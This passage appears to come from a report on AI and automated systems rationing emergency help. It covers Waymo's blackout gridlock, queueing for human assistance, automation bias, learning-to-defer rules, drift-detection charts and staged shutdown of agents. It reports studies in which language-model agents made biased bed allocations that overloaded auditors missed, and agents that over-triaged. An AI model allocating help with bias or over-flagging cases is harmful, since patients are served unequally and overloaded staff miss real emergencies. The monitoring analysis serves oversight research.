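The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. SFMTA cautions that city staff probably left out many incidents because they were busy, and that they keep records to run emergency services, not to evaluate robotaxis. It is also hard to separate the effects of the stopped cars from those of the power cut, and most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to driverless cars.

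Waymo and the city both had an interest in how the regulator saw the event. Waymo argued that the event raised no safety issues for the new rules to address, while the city wanted mandatory emergency plans and more data from the companies. They also disagreed on some facts. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency crews had moved its cars, but the city had records of at least four.

The logged times of individual calls and delays are better evidence than either side's totals. Waymo's 96% figure is a poor measure of the effect on traffic, because a car that blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes and then drives off counts the same as one that waits two minutes at a congested merge. The city could not check the effect on its own, because Waymo treats detailed data on where and how long its cars stopped as confidential.

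The hotline was supposed to let the city override individual cars, but callers had to wait in a queue there too. Dispatchers had the same problem during an emergency on 8 June 2025, when they made five calls to the hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo. The mayor also contacted the company directly during the December power cut. Having the mayor intervene is useful as a last resort, but cities should not have to depend on it.

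Suspending the service didn't immediately clear the streets either. Some of the reports after 5:55 p.m. may describe earlier events, but dispatchers were still calling the hotline about two hours later. The suspension prevented new rides, but cars already out still had to park or return to a depot, presumably past more dark traffic lights.

### When the doubts share a cause

Such a system can quickly run out of human help. Suppose each of a fleet's 800 cars sends two requests an hour, and each of its 50 assistants can clear 20. The assistants would receive 1,600 requests an hour but could clear only 1,000, so the backlog would grow by 600 an hour.

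The growth slows as more cars stop, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If N is the number of cars, r the hourly requests from each moving car, c the assistants' total capacity and B the number of cars waiting, then

dB/dt = r(N − B) − c

and the backlog levels off at

B* = N − c/r = 800 − 1,000/2 = 300

At that point, 300 cars are stopped at any moment, and each waits about 18 minutes for an answer. Stopped cars also get in the way of others. If this doubles each moving car's requests to four an hour, the backlog levels off at 550 cars and the wait rises to 33 minutes.

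Fifty assistants might have seemed generous before the power cut, because the fleet would need far fewer on an ordinary day. Suppose each car ordinarily needs help once every four hours. The fleet then sends 200 requests an hour, and at three minutes each, they keep ten assistants busy on average. If cars get into difficulty independently, the number needing help at any moment has a standard deviation of about √10, or roughly 3, so twenty assistants would almost always be enough. In the power cut, the fleet would need 80 just to keep up with requests.

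A larger fleet makes the mistake more tempting. With 3,200 cars, the company needs an average of 40 assistants on an ordinary day, with a standard deviation of only about 6, so about 60 are enough. That is three times as many assistants for four times as many cars. In a power cut that affects the whole fleet, the company needs 320 assistants.

If a service has only enough reviewers for uncertain cases that arise independently, they won't keep up when one cause makes many cases uncertain at once. This also applies to an AI that sorts emergency calls and passes the uncertain ones to a person. Tests on ordinary days might show that it refers 5% of calls, and the service would staff for that. On an evening like Melbourne's, hundreds of callers could have the same unfamiliar problem, and the AI might refer most of them.

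Requests for human help also need to be sorted by urgency. If assistants answer them in order of arrival, a car blocking a fire engine may wait behind dozens that are blocking no one. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suspects that Waymo lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests once they exceeded its assistants' capacity. He notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock could have required freeing particular cars first. He acknowledges that this is partly speculation, and he wrote it before Waymo had filed its account.

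### Earlier warnings and earlier stops

Waymo now alerts staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut, so that cars there send fewer requests.

The alert doesn't add capacity, but it should lead to an earlier suspension. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension, which was still fast compared with other cases. London's ambulance service kept its failing dispatch software running for more than a day in 1992, and the Michigan hospital took three to four weeks to pause its sepsis alerts. A sudden rise in requests for help is a useful warning for any system that refers uncertain cases, because staff can see it before they know whether the decisions were right.

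Marking a region reduces r. In the hypothetical fleet, no backlog forms if each car sends fewer than c/N = 1.25 requests an hour. But marking a region also removes a human check in the same conditions that led the cars to ask for help. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its first public account of the event, says the company introduced these checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked during smaller power cuts. It adds that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. If assistants almost always told the cars to go ahead, removing most of the checks would make little difference to safety. Waymo did not say how often assistants told a car to wait.

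The fix also covers only power cuts, and the next problems had other causes. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars contributed to gridlock. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026), Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state that, by some reports, the manual overrides for public safety crews had not worked as designed. Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons.

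Waymo suspended its San Francisco service on November 18 after several of its cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). It agreed to pause service before the next storm, five days later (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*).

Taking the cars off the road before the trouble starts avoids the worst difficulty of December, but it requires a forecast, and earthquakes can't be forecast. It also leaves people without transport. Smith told ABC7 San Francisco that restrictions could be a short-term solution in some situations, but that an emergency room technician still has to get to the hospital.

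An ambulance service can't stop operating, so it can switch off its allocation software only if staff have a fallback. London's experience in 2017 suggests that services should test that fallback under heavy load. SFMTA asks for similar preparation for robotaxis, including emergency plans that expand as the fleet grows and joint exercises with city agencies, some of them on the road.

### Do people correct bad advice?

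Even when staff have time to check a recommendation, they may not correct it. Automation bias can make them follow wrong advice (a *commission error*) or fail to act because the system gave no alert (an *omission error*).

Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, tested how much AI advice sways doctors in a simulated shortage of intensive care beds. They gave 32 physicians in Vienna the records of 59 critically ill patients and four hours to assess them all. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival, saw an estimate that supposedly came from a machine-learning system, and then gave a final estimate. The influence of the advice is its *weight*:

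weight on advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Physicians in the study gave the advice a median weight of 0.33. For example, a physician who starts at 60% and sees advice of 30% would settle on 50%, moving 10 of the 30 percentage points towards the advice. The physicians did not change their estimate at all in 30% of cases, and in the others they typically moved about halfway towards the advice.

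The median change was only four percentage points, but it could matter for patients near the cutoff. Each additional point of estimated survival raised the odds of admission to intensive care by about 16%, so four more points would raise an even chance of admission to about 64%.

The physicians gave the software's advice this much weight even though they rated their trust in it at only 4 out of 10. Showing the reasons for an estimate made no significant difference. This is weak evidence against explanations in general, because the graphic showed random values and included some fictional factors, so a physician who studied it closely had good reason to be sceptical. The experiment also didn't test whether the advice made the estimates more accurate.

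Wording can affect how much harm bad advice does. In *Just Following AI Orders*, participants decided whether to send police or medical help to people in a mental health crisis. According to MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, one group received no advice, and the other four received advice from a biased or unbiased model, phrased as either a recommendation or a description. People without advice showed no bias. *Just Following AI Orders* reports that recommendations from the biased model led both clinicians and non-experts to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same model only flagged a feature of the situation, their decisions stayed unbiased.

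This suggests that dispatch software should show dispatchers what it has detected without recommending a response. But dispatchers take longer to act on a description than on a recommendation, and in a surge they may stop reading descriptions, as Melbourne's dispatchers stopped reading case notes.

Automation bias is not universal. Copenhagen's dispatchers ignored many alerts, and *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* found that laypeople often disregarded incorrect advice about how urgently they needed care, especially when it came from ChatGPT. A good symptom-checking app improved their decisions, but ChatGPT did not. People may resist bad advice more easily when they have evidence of their own, such as a caller's voice or their own symptoms, whereas Laxar's physicians had only paper records.

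### Overrides that make decisions worse

Many laws nevertheless rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 emphasise that people keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful" without defining the word. He argues that most research shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies give a false sense of security and shift blame onto front-line staff. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, makes a similar criticism of oversight in health care, where clinicians often work under constraints that keep them from properly questioning an AI's output.

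Green cites evidence that people reject good advice as well as follow bad advice. American judges often overrule risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, which increases the number of people in jail. They also tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. A judge may sometimes know something that the score leaves out, so not every such override is a mistake, but this is a much weaker explanation for the racial difference.

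Green also cites a counterexample from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

Whether overrides help depends on how often the system is wrong as well as on the people. Let q be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, h the share of those errors that people correct, and f the share of good decisions that they wrongly overrule. The final error rate is

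q(1 − h) + (1 − q)f

so overrides help only if qh is greater than (1 − q)f. Three invented cases show how much this can vary.

| Situation | System's errors (q) | Errors corrected (h) | Good decisions overruled (f) | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 10% | 50% | 10% | 14% |
| Distribution shift, staff have time | 40% | 50% | 10% | 26% |
| Distribution shift, staff overloaded | 40% | 20% | 20% | 44% |

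On an ordinary day, overrides make things worse because there are so many good decisions to overrule. After a distribution shift, the same staff, overriding in the same way, prevent more than a third of the errors. A service that banned overrides because they did harm in normal times would lose this protection when it needed it most. London's managers did roughly this in 1992. But overrides stop helping if the crisis also leaves staff too busy to judge cases properly.

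Green's evidence comes largely from courts and police work in ordinary times, so it can't show which of the last two rows is closer to a real emergency. His critique also covers only human judgement on individual decisions. It gives no reason to doubt that people can stop a whole system. To do that, they have to recognise that something is generally wrong, but they don't need to find each error. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they rely on it, and a surge exercise could provide some of that evidence.

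### Dividing triage between a person and an agent

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared ways of sharing triage decisions between a person and a software agent in a simulated pandemic. In February 2021, they asked 21 people without medical training to play a doctor with three intensive care beds and six ward beds. Each participant triaged four sets of 16 invented patients, first alone and then with the agent in three roles. The agent gave advice, handled the patients the participant assigned to it, or triaged everyone by itself after the participant stated some moral preferences. It followed a scoring formula and used no machine learning.

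A medical expert had judged in advance which decisions complied with simplified Dutch triage guidelines. Compliance was highest when the participant and the agent divided the patients between them, and next highest when the agent only advised. More simulated patients also survived under these two arrangements than when the agent triaged everyone. The fully autonomous agent did not significantly outperform participants working alone on either measure.

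One reason may be that people planned ahead. Many participants realised that following the guidelines for each patient would soon fill the intensive care beds. They sometimes sent a severely ill but fit patient to the ward, against the guidelines, and kept the bed for someone who might need it more. This improved compliance for the group as a whole. The agent could not adapt its decisions when the participants' goals changed in this way.

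Some of the improvement with the agent could come from practice, because everyone in the study did the task alone first, although the order of the other three rounds was random. The model that determined who survived is not claimed to be medically accurate, and a better agent might have planned ahead too. Doctors might also behave differently from laypeople. In *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, an earlier study with the same kind of simulation, three of seven medical experts preferred an agent that only advised, and two more wanted to combine advice with dividing the patients. Two of the experts found that patients arrived too fast.

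Participants reported a lower moral burden when the agent made all the decisions, which could benefit exhausted staff. But their ratings of how much control they had did not differ significantly between the arrangements, even though one of them left them unable to change any decision. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest difference. Still, a hospital should not judge its oversight by whether staff say they feel in control. It could insert known errors into a drill run at the pace of a real surge, then count how many of them staff catch and how many good decisions they overrule.

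## What should an AI allocation agent do in conditions it was not built for?

An AI allocation agent should handle a case itself only when this is likely to do less harm than asking a person or using a simpler fallback. The best choice can change within an hour, because in a crisis the agent may make more mistakes and people take longer to answer. An *agent* here is software that can carry out allocation decisions as well as recommend them. Few such agents work in real emergencies yet, so most of the evidence comes from simulations, old hospital records and other fields.

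### Comparing new cases with old ones

Staff often learn what happened to patients too late to notice a rise in errors, so monitoring usually starts with the incoming cases. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) did this for a machine-learning model that predicts death within two weeks, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They compared the model's predictions for recent and earlier patients, using a statistical test that checks whether predictions differ more between the two groups than within each group. The test can be run before the patients' outcomes are known.

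The test found no shift when Subasri and colleagues applied it to the whole pandemic period. With a rolling 14-day window, it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's lockdown. A short window can reveal a brief shift that a longer one hides, but it also contains fewer cases. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that detection depends heavily on sample size. Updating the model whenever the test found a shift improved the model's performance during the pandemic.

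Less dramatic changes also hurt the model's performance. When one hospital changed how often it ordered two common blood tests, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

This kind of comparison can't detect every dangerous change. In the earlier home ventilator example, the patient's record and the model's prediction stay the same when the power fails. To catch this kind of concept shift, somebody has to check how recent cases turned out. Suppose staff call back 20 random patients and raise an alarm if the agent was wrong about eight or more. If its usual error rate is 20%, the chance of a false alarm is about 3%. If the rate has doubled to 40%, the check detects the increase 58% of the time.

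### One test, its false alarms and its delay

Rates are easier to monitor than individual cases. A service can count calls, alerts or requests for human help, and compare each count with the usual number for that time of day. A common method is the *cumulative sum* chart, or CUSUM, which adds up small deviations until they become convincing. If x is the new count, μ its usual average and σ its usual standard deviation, then z = (x − μ)/σ, and the running total is

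C(new) = max(0, C(old) + z − k)

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second total does the same for decreases. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, k is generally half the size of the shift the user wants to detect quickly.

JMP, a statistics software company, publishes the average number of readings before an alarm for k = 0.5 and h = 5. The simpler Shewhart chart tests each reading separately.

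| Size of shift, in standard deviations | Simple chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The call centre in the earlier examples normally receives 100 calls an hour. If calls arrive independently, the standard deviation is √100 = 10. The Institute of Medicine's example of a contingency trigger, a 20% rise, is then two standard deviations. Each hour at that rate adds 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 to the total, which reaches 6 in the fourth hour and sets off the alarm. False alarms happen about once every 19 days.

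The centre could also count calls every 15 minutes. The average is then 25 and the standard deviation 5, so the same rise is only one standard deviation. Detecting it takes 10.4 readings, or only 2.6 hours, but there is a false alarm about every five days. Raising h would make false alarms rarer and detection slower. Prathapan, who works at the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a tool that chooses the settings from an acceptable false-alarm rate and then estimates the detection delay.

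CUSUM is more useful for slower changes, such as a gradual increase in the share of cases that an agent refers to people, than for a sudden surge like Melbourne's in 2016, which people could notice without a chart. But a service that monitors 20 independent quantities with these settings should expect a false alarm about every 23 readings. The first response to an alarm should therefore be something quick, like the check of 20 patients, rather than an immediate shutdown.

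Some newer monitors work like a gambler who bets that the data have changed and raises an alarm once the winnings are large enough. The chance that they ever raise a false alarm stays below a fixed limit, however long they run. But the bets lose money while conditions are normal, so later shifts can take longer to detect. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that one existing version took roughly nine times as long to detect a shift that came after 4,000 ordinary cases. This is a serious weakness in emergency work, where years can pass between disasters. The paper develops a method meant to detect late shifts quickly too.

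### Acting, deferring or falling back

Once the agent has reason to doubt a decision, it can act anyway or *defer*, which means passing the case to a person. Suppose the agent errs in 20% of cases and a human reviewer in 10%. An error does 100 units of harm, and each minute of waiting does 1. If the agent acts immediately, the expected harm is 0.20 × 100 = 20. If it defers and the reviewer answers after w minutes, the expected harm is 0.10 × 100 + w = 10 + w. Deferring is better only if the wait is under 10 minutes.

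More generally, let a and r be the error rates of the agent and the reviewer, E the cost of an error and m the cost of a minute. The agent should defer if

w < E × (a − r) / m

The right decision for the same case therefore changes as the queue grows. Five reviewers who take two minutes per case clear 2.5 cases a minute, so the wait reaches ten minutes once 25 cases are waiting. If two of the reviewers leave to answer phones, it gets there at 15. The limit also differs between cases:

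| Agent's chance of error | Longest worthwhile wait | Cases in the queue at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 minutes | 5 |
| 20% | 10 minutes | 25 |
| 30% | 20 minutes | 50 |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 100 |

In a surge, the agent should first stop deferring mildly doubtful cases, while still deferring the most doubtful ones. Where minutes matter more, as in a suspected cardiac arrest, every limit on waiting is shorter. If each minute of delay does 10 units of harm, a 20% chance of error justifies a wait of only one minute.

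Even this rule makes the agent defer too often in a long surge, because it counts only the deferred case's own wait. With five reviewers, each two-minute review also delays every later case in the queue by 0.4 minutes. If 50 more cases join before the queue next empties, this adds 20 to the harm from deferring, which is more than the 10 that the reviewer's better judgement prevents. The agent should then decide an ordinary doubtful case itself, however short the current wait.

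In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) derived the best rule for situations where deferring affects later cases this way. The rule again compares the expected loss from an error with the loss from deferring, but the loss from deferring now depends on the backlog and the time left. When they tested their algorithm on medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference while the experts kept up, but a large one once they fell behind.

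An agent also has to learn how often it is wrong, and it can learn this only from the cases it defers, because nobody checks the others. If it happens to be right about the first few cases of a certain kind, it could stop deferring them and never discover that it had overestimated its accuracy. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of the agent's accuracy until people have reviewed enough cases.

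Their mathematical guarantees assume that the experts are always right and that the mix of cases stays the same, but a crisis breaks both assumptions. An agent could discard its old accuracy estimates after an alarm, but it would then defer most cases just as the reviewers were getting busy. Tired reviewers also make more mistakes. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) therefore treats human accuracy as dependent on workload. In the example above, if the reviewers' error rate rises from 10% to 18%, the longest worthwhile wait falls from ten minutes to two.

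The third option is to use the fallback. Suppose the fallback is a printed protocol that errs in 25% of cases and takes three minutes longer, for a total penalty of 28, and a distribution shift raises the agent's own error rate to 35%.

| Situation | Agent acts | Reviewer decides | Printed protocol | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day, 5-minute wait | 20 | 15 | 28 | Reviewer |
| Ordinary day, 30-minute wait | 20 | 40 | 28 | Agent |
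| After the shift, 5-minute wait | 35 | 15 | 28 | Reviewer |
| After the shift, 30-minute wait | 35 | 40 | 28 | Printed protocol |

All of this requires a believable estimate of the chance of error, and the confidence ratings in the chatbot tests described earlier were nearly useless for that. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that gives a probability for every option at each step. It correctly diagnosed 86.5% of 546 emergency admissions in a median of 2.2 seconds. Agents built on language models reached 86.1% to 91.7% but took more than 90 seconds. At the costs used here, the most accurate agent is worth the extra time, because 5.2 percentage points fewer errors save 5.2 and a minute and a half costs 1.5. That changes if a shortage of computing power also makes cases queue for the agent.

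People also need to review deferred cases in order of risk. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a disaster in which language-model agents allocated hospital beds to pairs of patients who differed only in a trait such as nationality or religion. Other agents audited the decisions. When an auditor had time for only one review per round, the share of unequal decisions that were reviewed fell from 100% to 65.6%. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first, such as refusals of a bed, raised it to 91.7% with no extra capacity. Overloaded auditors missed bias mainly because they never reached some cases, since they spotted it about as well as before in the cases they did review. The percentages seem to rest on only a few dozen unequal decisions, all made by a small, older model (GPT-4o-mini), and human auditors might well get worse under pressure.

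### Planning for the average or for the worst case

Agents that allocate resources usually maximise expected benefit, which is the average benefit across possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Benefit here means the difference the resource would make. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which simulates 500 patients competing for 30 monitored beds, defines it as the reduction in a patient's risk, weighted by severity. Of two patients with equally severe conditions, one whose risk would fall from 30% to 10% should therefore get a bed before one whose risk would fall from 60% to 55%.

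*Robust optimisation* instead chooses the plan that does best in the worst plausible case. Suppose a storm is coming and an ambulance service has one spare crew, which can wait in the north of the city or in the centre. The table shows how many patients the crew would reach in time.

| Crew waits in | Storm hits north (70%) | Storm hits south (30%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 2 | 7.6 | 2 |
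| Centre | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7 |

An agent that maximises expected benefit sends the crew north, while one that uses robust planning keeps it in the centre. If the forecast probability is right, a crew in the centre reaches 0.6 fewer patients on average than a crew in the north. But the north is better on average only if the chance that the storm hits there is above 62.5%. If the forecast was overconfident and the true chance is 55%, a crew in the north will reach 6.4 patients on average, fewer than in the centre.

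*Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (Kilb, Bienstock and Newman, 2026) recommends robust planning when planners can't justify reliable probabilities or prefer protection against the worst case. A shift alarm is a good reason to doubt an agent's probabilities, so the agent could maximise expected benefit in ordinary conditions and plan more robustly after an alarm.

Robust planning has a weakness, because someone has to decide which cases are plausible. If the planner adds a flood that blocks the centre, a crew based there would reach one patient and a crew in the north would reach three. The worst case is then two patients reached from the north and one from the centre, so the robust choice is to base the crew in the north, even if the flood has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. An agent that plans for every conceivable disaster may prepare badly for the likely ones.

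Kilb and colleagues combine the two methods in a case study of Typhoon Noru (2022). They use expected values to decide when supplies should leave a distant depot, because storm forecasts come with probabilities that improve as the storm approaches. Leaving early saves time, but the supplies may end up in the wrong place. For the last stretch, nobody can predict which road will fail. Their method finds the roads that carry a large share of the deliveries and adds a penalty for using them, which spreads the trucks over several routes.

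### When erring towards urgency is cautious

Designers of medical triage agents often prefer over-triage, because a missed emergency seems worse than an unnecessary call. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind from AnsibleHealth, a company that monitors people with chronic illnesses at home. The agent uses a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, that can look up medical records. It assigns each blood pressure, oxygen or weight reading one of four levels of urgency.

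Six clinicians also rated 500 readings from a single weekday, with three clinicians rating each one. A majority agreed on 467 readings. The agent rated 22.5% of those 467 higher than the majority did and 8.1% lower. It recognised 23 of 24 emergencies.

The clinicians agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, so some of the agent's ratings that were counted as errors may have been correct. Two physicians re-examined the 17 largest over-ratings and eventually decided that none was clear over-triage. But they could see the agent's reasoning, which may have persuaded them, so their review is weaker evidence than it seems.

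Over-triage is cautious as long as staff can deal with all the flagged cases. The agent rated 56 of the 467 readings as emergencies, each requiring contact within an hour, and 23 of those 56 were real emergencies. If all the readings arrived at once and staff could call only 30 patients in that hour, calling the 56 in random order would reach about 12 of the 23 (30 × 23/56). If a hypothetical stricter agent flagged only 20 readings, 18 of them correctly, staff would reach all 18 emergencies. With time for 60 calls, staff would reach all 23 using the first agent, but still only 18 using the stricter one.

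The threshold for calling something an emergency should depend on how many emergencies staff can handle. Ranking the flagged cases would help even more, if the agent can do it well. Extra rules don't necessarily reduce over-triage. *DispatchRAG* (2026), which tests dispatch decisions based on videos of traffic accidents, describes models with added rules that over-triaged a minor collision needing only the police.

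### Two DARPA programmes

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds a programme called In the Moment, which tries to match an agent's triage choices to those of human decision-makers when information is poor and there may be no single right answer. The software company Kitware received $11.5 million to build such agents from language models. Kitware's *When Resources Are Limited and Stakes Are High* (2026) describes a system that assesses each possible action against attributes that guide human decisions, then recommends an action and gives reasons that a person can challenge.

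The attributes can conflict. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a medical triage dataset that covers six of them, including fairness, risk aversion, protocol focus and moral desert (whether someone deserves help). In one scenario, a thief has the more serious injuries. An unadjusted model treats the thief first because those injuries are more severe, but a model aligned to moral desert might not.

Matching a commander's attributes could make an agent more predictable in a situation that no protocol covers. It doesn't make the agent's decisions better, and the agent would also copy the commander's mistakes. Kitware gives no figures on how well the matching works.

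The DARPA Triage Challenge is a competition in which robots assess casualties from a distance. In *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) added a *Bayesian network*, a model of how injuries and symptoms affect each other's probabilities, to one team's robots. Emergency medicine experts supplied the relationships, so the network needed no training data from past disasters, although the robots also used separate AI models for images and sound.

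The network can give an estimate even when a sensor fails. Suppose the chance of severe bleeding is 90% with a leg amputation and 10% without one. If smoke hides the legs and one casualty in five has an amputation, the estimate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%. A medic can use that number to decide whom to check first.

In two field scenarios with 20 casualties, played by volunteers and mannequins, the network raised the share of possible findings reported correctly from 14% to 53%. Most of the gain came from reporting more findings, 171 of a possible 180 compared with 55 for the robots alone. Accuracy among reported findings rose only from 46% to 56%. For severe bleeding, which is marked either present or absent, 12 of 19 reports were right, little better than guessing. A third scenario, a plane crash, produced no usable results because the hardware failed beforehand.

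A system that always gives an answer can be risky if users see the answer without its probability. But the network runs in under a millisecond on a cheap, old computer, so it could be part of a fallback when the internet connection fails.

### Language models in simulated disasters

*FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five recent language models allocate help while conditions change. The models controlled robots in simulated burning houses. Each run lasted five minutes, and the fire kept spreading while a model was choosing its next action. In the hardest task, four robots had to put out fires, find people and lead them to safety.

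When working from camera images, all five models saved less property and protected people's health less well than human players did.

| | Human teams | GPT-6.1 Terra | Range of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property saved | 42.3% | 31.6% | 12.8% to 27.0% |
| Health protected | 48.9% | 38.2% | 9.2% to 25.7% |
| People brought to safety | 58.3% | 66.7% | 0% to 27.8% |

GPT-6.1 Terra got more people out than the human teams did, but those people had suffered more harm on the way. The comparison included only three human teams, and most of the models were faster, lighter versions, so stronger ones might do better.

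More information didn't always lead to better decisions. In a task with one robot and written descriptions instead of images, GPT-6.1 Terra explored 72% of the scene and saved 19% of the property, while Claude Haiku 5.5 explored 37% and saved 24%. The situation gets worse while an agent looks into another room, just as it does while the agent defers to a person.

Testing only for property saved would also have missed a large difference between two OpenAI models. With written descriptions and four robots, they saved almost the same amount of property (40% and 41%), but one brought 86% of the people to safety and the other 53%.

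Other tests cover larger disasters. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) describes 25 simulated wildfire missions with up to 50 workers. Some missions include unexpected changes partway through. *DisasterBench* (2026) tests whether language models can plan disaster-response workflows, and states that its results are not evidence of reliable autonomous disaster management. A service could use simulations like these to reject a bad agent, but a good result would be a weak reason to trust an agent with real patients.

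### Surge drills and shutdown in stages

The choice between agent, reviewer and fallback depends on how well each works in a surge, which a service can measure in a drill. Staff could replay calls from a past disaster at the original speed, with only the number of people who would realistically be at work. The organisers could add duplicate calls, wrong vehicle positions and a server failure. They should record how long it takes someone to stop the agent, how many cases an hour staff can handle without it, and how many of those they get wrong.

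The fallback's speed matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose the call centre can handle 120 calls an hour with its software and 80 on paper. At 60 calls an hour, switching to paper causes no serious delay. At the normal daytime rate of 100, the backlog grows by 20 calls an hour, and at 150 it grows by 70. A drill should therefore simulate heavy demand and include the return to the main system.

Stopping doesn't have to be all or nothing. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, adapt four severity levels from a US military safety standard. Software handles negligible faults automatically. Staff check marginal ones by sampling. Critical faults require human review before anyone relies on the result, and catastrophic ones halt the automation. For a dispatch agent, the stages might look like this:

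| What staff observe | What the agent still does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| An unusual rate of calls or referrals | Everything | Check a random sample of recent decisions |
| More errors, but reviewers can keep up | Recommends assignments | Approve each one |
| More errors, and reviews take too long | Logs calls and tracks vehicles | Assign ambulances by the printed protocol |
| Wrong calls or vehicle positions in the records | Nothing | Use paper and radio |

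In a sudden surge, the service may have to skip the second stage, because approving every decision takes the most staff time. It also makes sense to set a stricter condition for switching the agent back on than for switching it off. Otherwise, staff could have to switch back and forth between two procedures when the error rate is close to the limit.

Stages only work if monitoring can detect the errors. Boston and colleagues tested their method on an agent that processed invented accounting documents. The method reliably found faults in how the agent's parts worked together, but documents with deliberately inserted errors produced the same signals as clean ones. A dispatch service would therefore still need the random checks by people.

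### When a degraded model is still better

A model can get much worse and still be better than whatever would replace it, so switching it off at the first sign of a shift could cost lives. The Western Australian admission model, for example, still ranked patients well years after it was trained, even though its bed forecasts had drifted.

Kim and colleagues' results show how badly simple rules can perform. They tested two such rules on the same 467 readings, 104 of which the clinicians judged to need action within a day.

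| | Readings needing action that it flagged | Unnecessary flags |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 92 of 104 | 52 |
| Fixed thresholds | 102 of 104 | 148 |
| Thresholds based on each patient's recent readings | 19 of 104 | 22 |

The third method missed over 80% of these readings because it treated a patient's usual values as normal even when they were dangerous. If that method were the fallback, the agent could miss four times as many readings as it does now and still be the better choice. The fixed thresholds would be a reasonable fallback for a team with time to check many false alarms, but not for an overloaded one. However, most of the authors work for the company that makes the agent, and data from a single weekday can't show how any of the three would perform in a crisis.

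The objection is right that a shift alarm alone is a poor reason to stop. The agent should stop if it now does worse than the fallback, taking into account the delay that the fallback causes. To compare the two for a particular system, its operators should first run both on the same cases from several past surges and have clinicians judge the results without knowing which method produced them. This can reveal large differences in accuracy but not how callers and crews would react to delays, so the fallback's speed has to be measured in drills.

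A trial during a real surge would be more convincing, and it could be ethical when nobody knows which method is better. To distinguish an error rate of 35% from one of 28%, a trial would need about 690 cases for each method (with the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). A large ambulance service gets that many in a day or two, but a small hospital may never see that many in a single surge.

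Assigning individual calls at random wouldn't work well, though. The two methods would share the same ambulances, so a bad decision under one method could delay patients assigned to the other. The service would have to alternate between methods by district or by blocks of several hours. Cases in the same district or block have a lot in common, so the trial would need more than 690 cases for each method, probably from more than one disaster.

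## Who has the right to decide how a system rations help?

A legislature, or a public body answerable to it, has the strongest claim to decide what a rationing system should aim for and whose interests count. Doctors and engineers are better placed to predict who will survive and to apply the rules to a particular patient. But hospitals, health departments and software suppliers have often settled both kinds of question themselves.

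The trials in the previous section could show which method saves more patients, but not who has the right to decide that saving the most patients is the goal. That is a question of *legitimacy*, the standing that gives people reason to accept a decision even when it goes against them. Legitimacy is different from being right. A passer-by who took over a hospital's ventilators would have no right to do so, even if he saved the most lives. People can also have reason to go along with a proper authority's mistake until somebody corrects it.

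### Outcomes, procedures and votes

Suppose a patient with failing lungs reaches a hospital that has one ventilator left. A triage team compares the patient's score with another patient's and gives the ventilator to the other patient, and the first patient dies. Whether the family has reason to accept the decision depends on what makes such decisions legitimate.

On the *outcome view*, the refusal was legitimate if the team's rule produces the best results overall. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued for a version of this view in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), where he says an authority is normally legitimate when people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A doctor who wants to save as many patients as possible should then defer to a score if it picks out survivors better than the doctor can.

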